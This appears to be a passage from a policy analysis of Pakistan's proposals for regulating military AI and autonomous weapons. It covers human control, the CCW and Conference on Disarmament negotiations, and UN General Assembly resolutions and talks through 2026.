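The words "without human control" would add something new but are difficult to apply. If some autonomous weapons count as being under human control, as Pakistan's wording suggests, that control must come before activation, when a person chooses the area, the kind of target and the time limit. The crew of a Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon that Indian forces may have used in May 2025, chooses where to send it but not which radar it hits. The proposed wording would not settle whether a human controlled such an attack. Pakistan could say that no one did,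 and India could reply that the crew did when they decided where and when to launch.

Pakistan had been working on a ban since at least 2023, when it gave the CCW's expert group a proposal for a legal instrument (GGE.1/2023/WP.3/Rev.1). It gave the group another working paper in 2024 (GGE.1/2024/WP.7). In its 2025 submission, it praised the eleven guiding principles the group agreed in 2019, but complained that progress since then had been slow and had produced principles rather than "concrete regulations".

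### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United Kingdom have argued that existing humanitarian law can deal with autonomous weapons if states apply it properly, and India has called a binding treaty premature. The law already covers every weapon, including those not yet invented, and holds people responsible for how they use them. A treaty with detailed technical rules could soon be out of date. Governments might also treat anything it did not ban as permitted, and the countries with the most advanced weapons might refuse to join.

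The United States objects more broadly. In 2025 it voted against a general resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one the year before. It said the new text risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over the technology, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025).

Austria and the International Committee of the Red Cross want binding rules. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, as well as those designed to attack people. The best argument for binding rules is that existing law specifies which results a commander must avoid, but not how much a person must understand or decide before a machine attacks. Each army can therefore set its own standard. If a machine kills civilians in a way nobody foresaw, a court may struggle to hold anyone responsible. Pakistan similarly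 worries about commanders blaming AI.

Supporters of a treaty have the better case on this narrow point, because repeating that humanitarian law applies does not specify how long, or over how large an area, a weapon may search for targets on its own. A treaty would be an improvement only if it set such limits, which Pakistan's one-sentence proposal does not do.

Neither side's argument addresses Pakistan's fear of nuclear war. A nuclear missile launcher is a military target, so a drone that accurately finds and destroys one without harming civilians may comply with humanitarian law and still start a nuclear war. Pakistan seems to recognise this, since it agrees with critics who think the CCW has given "insufficient and declining attention" to the effects of AI weapons on security. A ban on uncontrolled autonomous weapons might prevent some accidental attacks on launchers, but it would not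 stop a government from using AI to find them and then ordering the strike itself.

### The talks on autonomous weapons in 2026

In September 2025 Pakistan and 41 other states said in a joint statement that the expert group's draft text was a good enough basis for negotiations. On 1 December the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, which called on the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those voting against, and China abstained. The United Nations lists neither Pakistan nor India as opposing or abstaining.

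This was much wider support than resolution 80/23 had received on the same day. Several nuclear-armed states, including France and the United Kingdom, had rejected the demand about their own command systems but did not oppose the resolution on autonomous weapons. But the CCW works by consensus, so Russia, the United States or Israel could still block an agreement there.

The expert group agreed on a text in September 2026. Pakistan had hoped that formal negotiations on a binding protocol might follow the treaty's Review Conference. On 21 November the conference decided to work towards an accord by 2028 but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. The talks could therefore still end in a political declaration, which any government could abandon without breaking the law. A few days after the decision, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that states should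 urgently begin negotiating a legally binding instrument, Geo News reported.

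## Where Pakistan wants the rules negotiated

Pakistan wants four existing UN bodies to share the work on military AI because, it argues, no single forum can deal with nuclear strategy, the laws of war and fast-changing technology at once. The nuclear questions, which matter most to Pakistan, would go to the Conference on Disarmament (CD), where every member has a veto.

### How the bodies would divide the work

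Pakistan wants the Conference on Disarmament (CD) to add an agenda item on military AI and set up a subsidiary group to work on it. The group would study how AI affects strategic stability and then negotiate measures such as a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. Pakistan proposed the agenda item in a 2023 working paper and was still asking for it in 2025.

The new agenda item may be unnecessary. The Conference on Disarmament's *Agenda for the 2024 session* (2024) already includes "Prevention of nuclear war, including all related matters", and Pakistan notes that AI fits under that heading. A separate item would give AI more prominence, but the Conference adopts its agenda by consensus, so any member could block the item before anyone discussed AI. Setting up a group under the existing item would require one fewer consensus decision.

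Pakistan wants the UN Disarmament Commission (UNDC) to write global and regional guidelines on confidence-building measures. These are steps that make misunderstandings less likely without limiting weapons, such as warning a neighbour before a missile test. The guidelines would cover technical safeguards and the spread of military AI, while protecting developing countries' access to peaceful AI. Limiting the spread of military AI conflicts with protecting that access, because many of the same chips and programs are used for both.

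According to the *Chair's summary* (2024), the UN Disarmament Commission began a three-year cycle of work on emerging technologies in 2024. In April 2025, Pakistan (2025) asked the working group on that subject to take up military AI. But the group's formal task is to recommend "common understandings" about emerging technologies in general, so it has to divide its time between AI and subjects such as biotechnology and quantum computing. As precedents, Pakistan cites guidelines from 1988 and 1993. Their age suggests that the Commission works slowly, though it has had more recent successes, including recommendations on outer space in 2023.

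Pakistan wants the First Committee to debate regular reports from the Secretary-General. It also wants the UN to keep a catalogue of military AI capabilities and their risks, based on information that governments volunteer. The reports could help the other bodies set their agendas by showing where governments are close to agreement.

A voluntary catalogue would probably have large gaps. Only 31 states sent views in time for the 2025 report, and a list of military capabilities is more sensitive than a statement of opinion. Pakistan would most like to know about Indian software for finding missiles, which India has good reason to leave out.

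Pakistan also suggests that the General Assembly could later set up an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join, and that the group might negotiate a UN register of military uses of AI. The model is presumably the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their imports and exports of weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft. Software would be harder to register, because an update can turn a program that analyses maps into one that picks targets. Pakistan prefers to use existing forums "for now", so the register is more a future idea than a current demand.

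Pakistan would leave the humanitarian and legal questions about autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It argues that the security questions belong elsewhere, citing unnamed "assessments" that the CCW has neglected them. The phrase it uses also appears in its own 2023 paper, so unless that paper took it from another source, Pakistan is citing its own assessment.

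In October 2025, Pakistan told the First Committee that it had set out its views on the forums in another Conference document, CD/2450. It repeated its April call for a "structured, multi-forum strategy" and mentioned no new tasks for any of the bodies.

This division of labour fits the UN's existing institutions, but it can split the nuclear risks Pakistan describes between two forums. A drone that hunts for missile launchers falls under the CCW because it is an autonomous weapon, while the danger that it destroys a nuclear missile falls under the CD. Diplomats in each body could leave the problem to the other. Pakistan says the forums should inform one another, but its plan doesn't give anyone the authority to decide which forum handles such a case.

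### Would a veto protect Pakistan or block the rules?

Pakistan prefers the Conference on Disarmament (CD) because it includes "all militarily significant states" and works by consensus, which protects each member's vital security interests. This is a serious argument for nuclear weapons, because none of the 118 states that voted for human control of nuclear command systems in December 2025 had them. An agreement among those states would do little to prevent a nuclear war.

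Pakistan also has few other places to negotiate with India. Ahmad (2025), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*, told the First Committee that the two countries last held formal talks on nuclear and conventional confidence-building in 2012. The ambassador blamed India for the lack of formal talks since then and repeated Pakistan's offer of a "Strategic Restraint Regime" for South Asia. If India will not hold separate talks, a forum that both countries already attend is more attractive to Pakistan.

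The Conference on Disarmament (CD), however, rarely negotiates anything. The last treaty its members drafted was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, in 1996. India blocked the consensus needed to adopt the text, so the treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. Neither India nor Pakistan has signed the treaty, and it cannot enter into force without them.

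In 2009 the Conference agreed on a programme of work that included negotiating a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, meaning the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that nuclear weapons need. Pakistan then used its veto to prevent the talks from starting. In February 2010 it told the Conference that it had to respond to capabilities, not intentions, and pointed to its neighbour's 1974 nuclear test, according to UN Geneva's *Secretary-General of the Conference Urges All Countries to Show Flexibility* (2010).

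Pakistan objects that a ban on future production would not cover existing stocks. For example, if India had enough material for 300 weapons and Pakistan had enough for 150, a ban could let India keep its lead permanently. Pakistan calls such a treaty a "non-starter" and says its main supporters are countries for which it would be "cost-free".

This is a reasonable objection to signing such a treaty, but a weaker one to negotiating it. The Shannon mandate, which the Conference accepted in 1995 as the terms of reference for the talks, allowed any country to raise the question of existing stocks once negotiations began. Pakistan now says the mandate is no longer useful. In autumn 2025 it voted against a paragraph of a First Committee resolution that asked the Conference to bear the 2009 programme in mind, though it supported the resolution as a whole.

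India could use the same reasoning against Pakistan's proposals on AI. India would probably lose more than Pakistan from limits on software that finds hidden missiles, and the United States and China would probably lose even more. Ahmad complained that the major military powers "only back proposals that would cost them nothing", but Pakistan would also give up less than its rivals under its own proposal. India, the United States or China could reject it for that reason in a body that works by consensus.

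Even a general commitment to human control might fail in the Conference on Disarmament. Russia has already called such a commitment speculative, and its objection alone would be enough to block it.

A country can avoid being bound by a treaty by refusing to sign it, but a veto also lets it stop everyone else from negotiating one. Pakistan might still want that power, since a treaty signed by most of the world would put political pressure on it to join. But if Pakistan wants rules on AI more than it fears bad ones, the Conference on Disarmament is a poor place to seek them, because any member can block negotiations.

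Pakistan hopes that AI could revive the Conference, which has shown some signs of activity. In June 2024 its members agreed on a decision about that year's work and introduced the idea of continuity between annual sessions, which UNODA counted as modest progress. Pakistan says the Conference also did substantive work in 2018, 2022 and 2025 because it moved away from the 2009 programme. None of those sessions produced a treaty. Countries that have waited since 2009 for talks on fissile material may be reluctant to let Pakistan's preferred subject go first.

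### Talks outside the UN

Pakistan accepts that talks outside the UN can encourage dialogue, but points out that they do not include everyone. It warns that pursuing them in isolation could cause "fragmentation", with different groups of countries adopting different rules. For example, governments have already made different promises about human control of nuclear weapons.

The best-known of these talks are the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Participants endorsed a "Call to Action" in the Netherlands in 2023 and a "Blueprint for Action" in South Korea in 2024. Spain was due to host the third summit in September 2025, but the organisers postponed it to February 2026, as Bruun and colleagues report.

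Pakistan hosted a REAIM consultation in Islamabad on 17–19 June 2025, about two months after warning the UN about fragmentation. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain co-hosted, and delegations from 17 countries attended, according to CW Pakistan's *Pakistan Hosts REAIM 2025 Consultations on Responsible Military AI Use* (2025). The UN's disarmament research institute helped run the meeting, where participants worked through scenarios involving AI in combat, surveillance and strategic command.

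This is less inconsistent than it looks, because hosting a consultation does not commit a government to the REAIM summits' conclusions. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, also brought military AI to the General Assembly. So far, the summits seem to have helped the UN's work more than they have competed with it.

Pakistan's support for a Chinese initiative is harder to reconcile with its warning. On 24 September 2026, Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar told the Security Council that Pakistan was a founding member of China's initiative to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. In the same speech, he urged countries to avoid fragmenting AI governance and to use UN forums open to every country, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

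The Chinese initiative concerns AI development in general, while Pakistan's four-body plan is about military AI. Bruun and colleagues note that the UN makes a similar distinction, since its new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI cover only non-military uses. This difference is a possible defence, but Dar's warning about fragmentation was not limited to military AI, and a new international organisation would add another forum.

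Dar seems to have worried mainly about exclusion. He said that efforts to control the pace of advanced AI could become "gatekeeping" if a few countries set the pace and held others back, and that decisions about the risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals." Pakistan finds this kind of fragmentation acceptable, perhaps because a founding member of a new organisation has less reason to fear being shut out of it.

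Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan's commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that Dar called for restraint and confidence-building measures on military AI to deal with miscalculation and shorter decision times. Neither outlet's account of the speech mentions the CD.

### One process instead of four

The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) contains both Pakistan's plan and the main alternative to it. In the report's conclusions, António Guterres recommended that states take steps towards a single process on military AI, open to all states. He praised the General Assembly's record of setting up such processes for other new technologies.

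In their replies, several governments wanted a dedicated process, such as an open-ended working group. Others thought it was too early for a new UN process, or wanted any process to work by consensus. Pakistan takes a middle position, preferring existing bodies for now but mentioning a working group as a possibility.

With a single process, a small foreign ministry could send one team of experts instead of following four sets of meetings. Diplomats could discuss a drone that threatens nuclear missiles without first deciding whether it is a humanitarian problem or a nuclear one. A process under the General Assembly would also include every UN member, while the CD has only 65 members. Pakistan says that universal membership makes the UN the right place for these talks, but it would send the most dangerous part of the subject to the CD.

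The General Assembly could also start a process by majority vote, but this advantage is limited because the countries that lose the vote can stay away.

The Assembly took a small step in this direction in December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The Netherlands and South Korea again proposed the resolution, and Pakistan was among its 66 co-sponsors. Burundi and four nuclear-armed states (Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea) voted against it.

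The resolution called for three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva in 2026, open to all states, international organisations, academics and civil society. UNODA says their purpose is to discuss the Secretary-General's report, including proposals for rules and possible next steps. The participants had no mandate to negotiate. Bruun and colleagues think the choice of Geneva suggests that governments wanted to draw on the expertise built up there during a decade of talks on autonomous weapons.

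The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that most of the discussion was about conventional warfare, though some participants warned about AI in nuclear command systems and many said humans must make decisions about nuclear weapons. Many participants also shared Pakistan's fear that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and make accidental escalation more likely.

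That gives some support to Pakistan's case for a separate nuclear forum. Military AI is such a broad subject that nuclear weapons can easily become a side issue in a three-day meeting. A longer process could set aside sessions on nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-armed states would still need to attend.

Participants considered options including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. They did not reach consensus, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, but participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), suggests that the exchanges could lead to a permanent forum uniting the scattered talks, but expects the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

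South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments use the following months to consider next steps for the General Assembly's autumn session. The resolution had also asked UNODA to give the First Committee, at that session, a factual summary of the exchanges. On autonomous weapons, where the CCW talks were already much further along, support in the Assembly barely changed. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states backed a resolution in autumn 2026, compared with 164 in December 2025.
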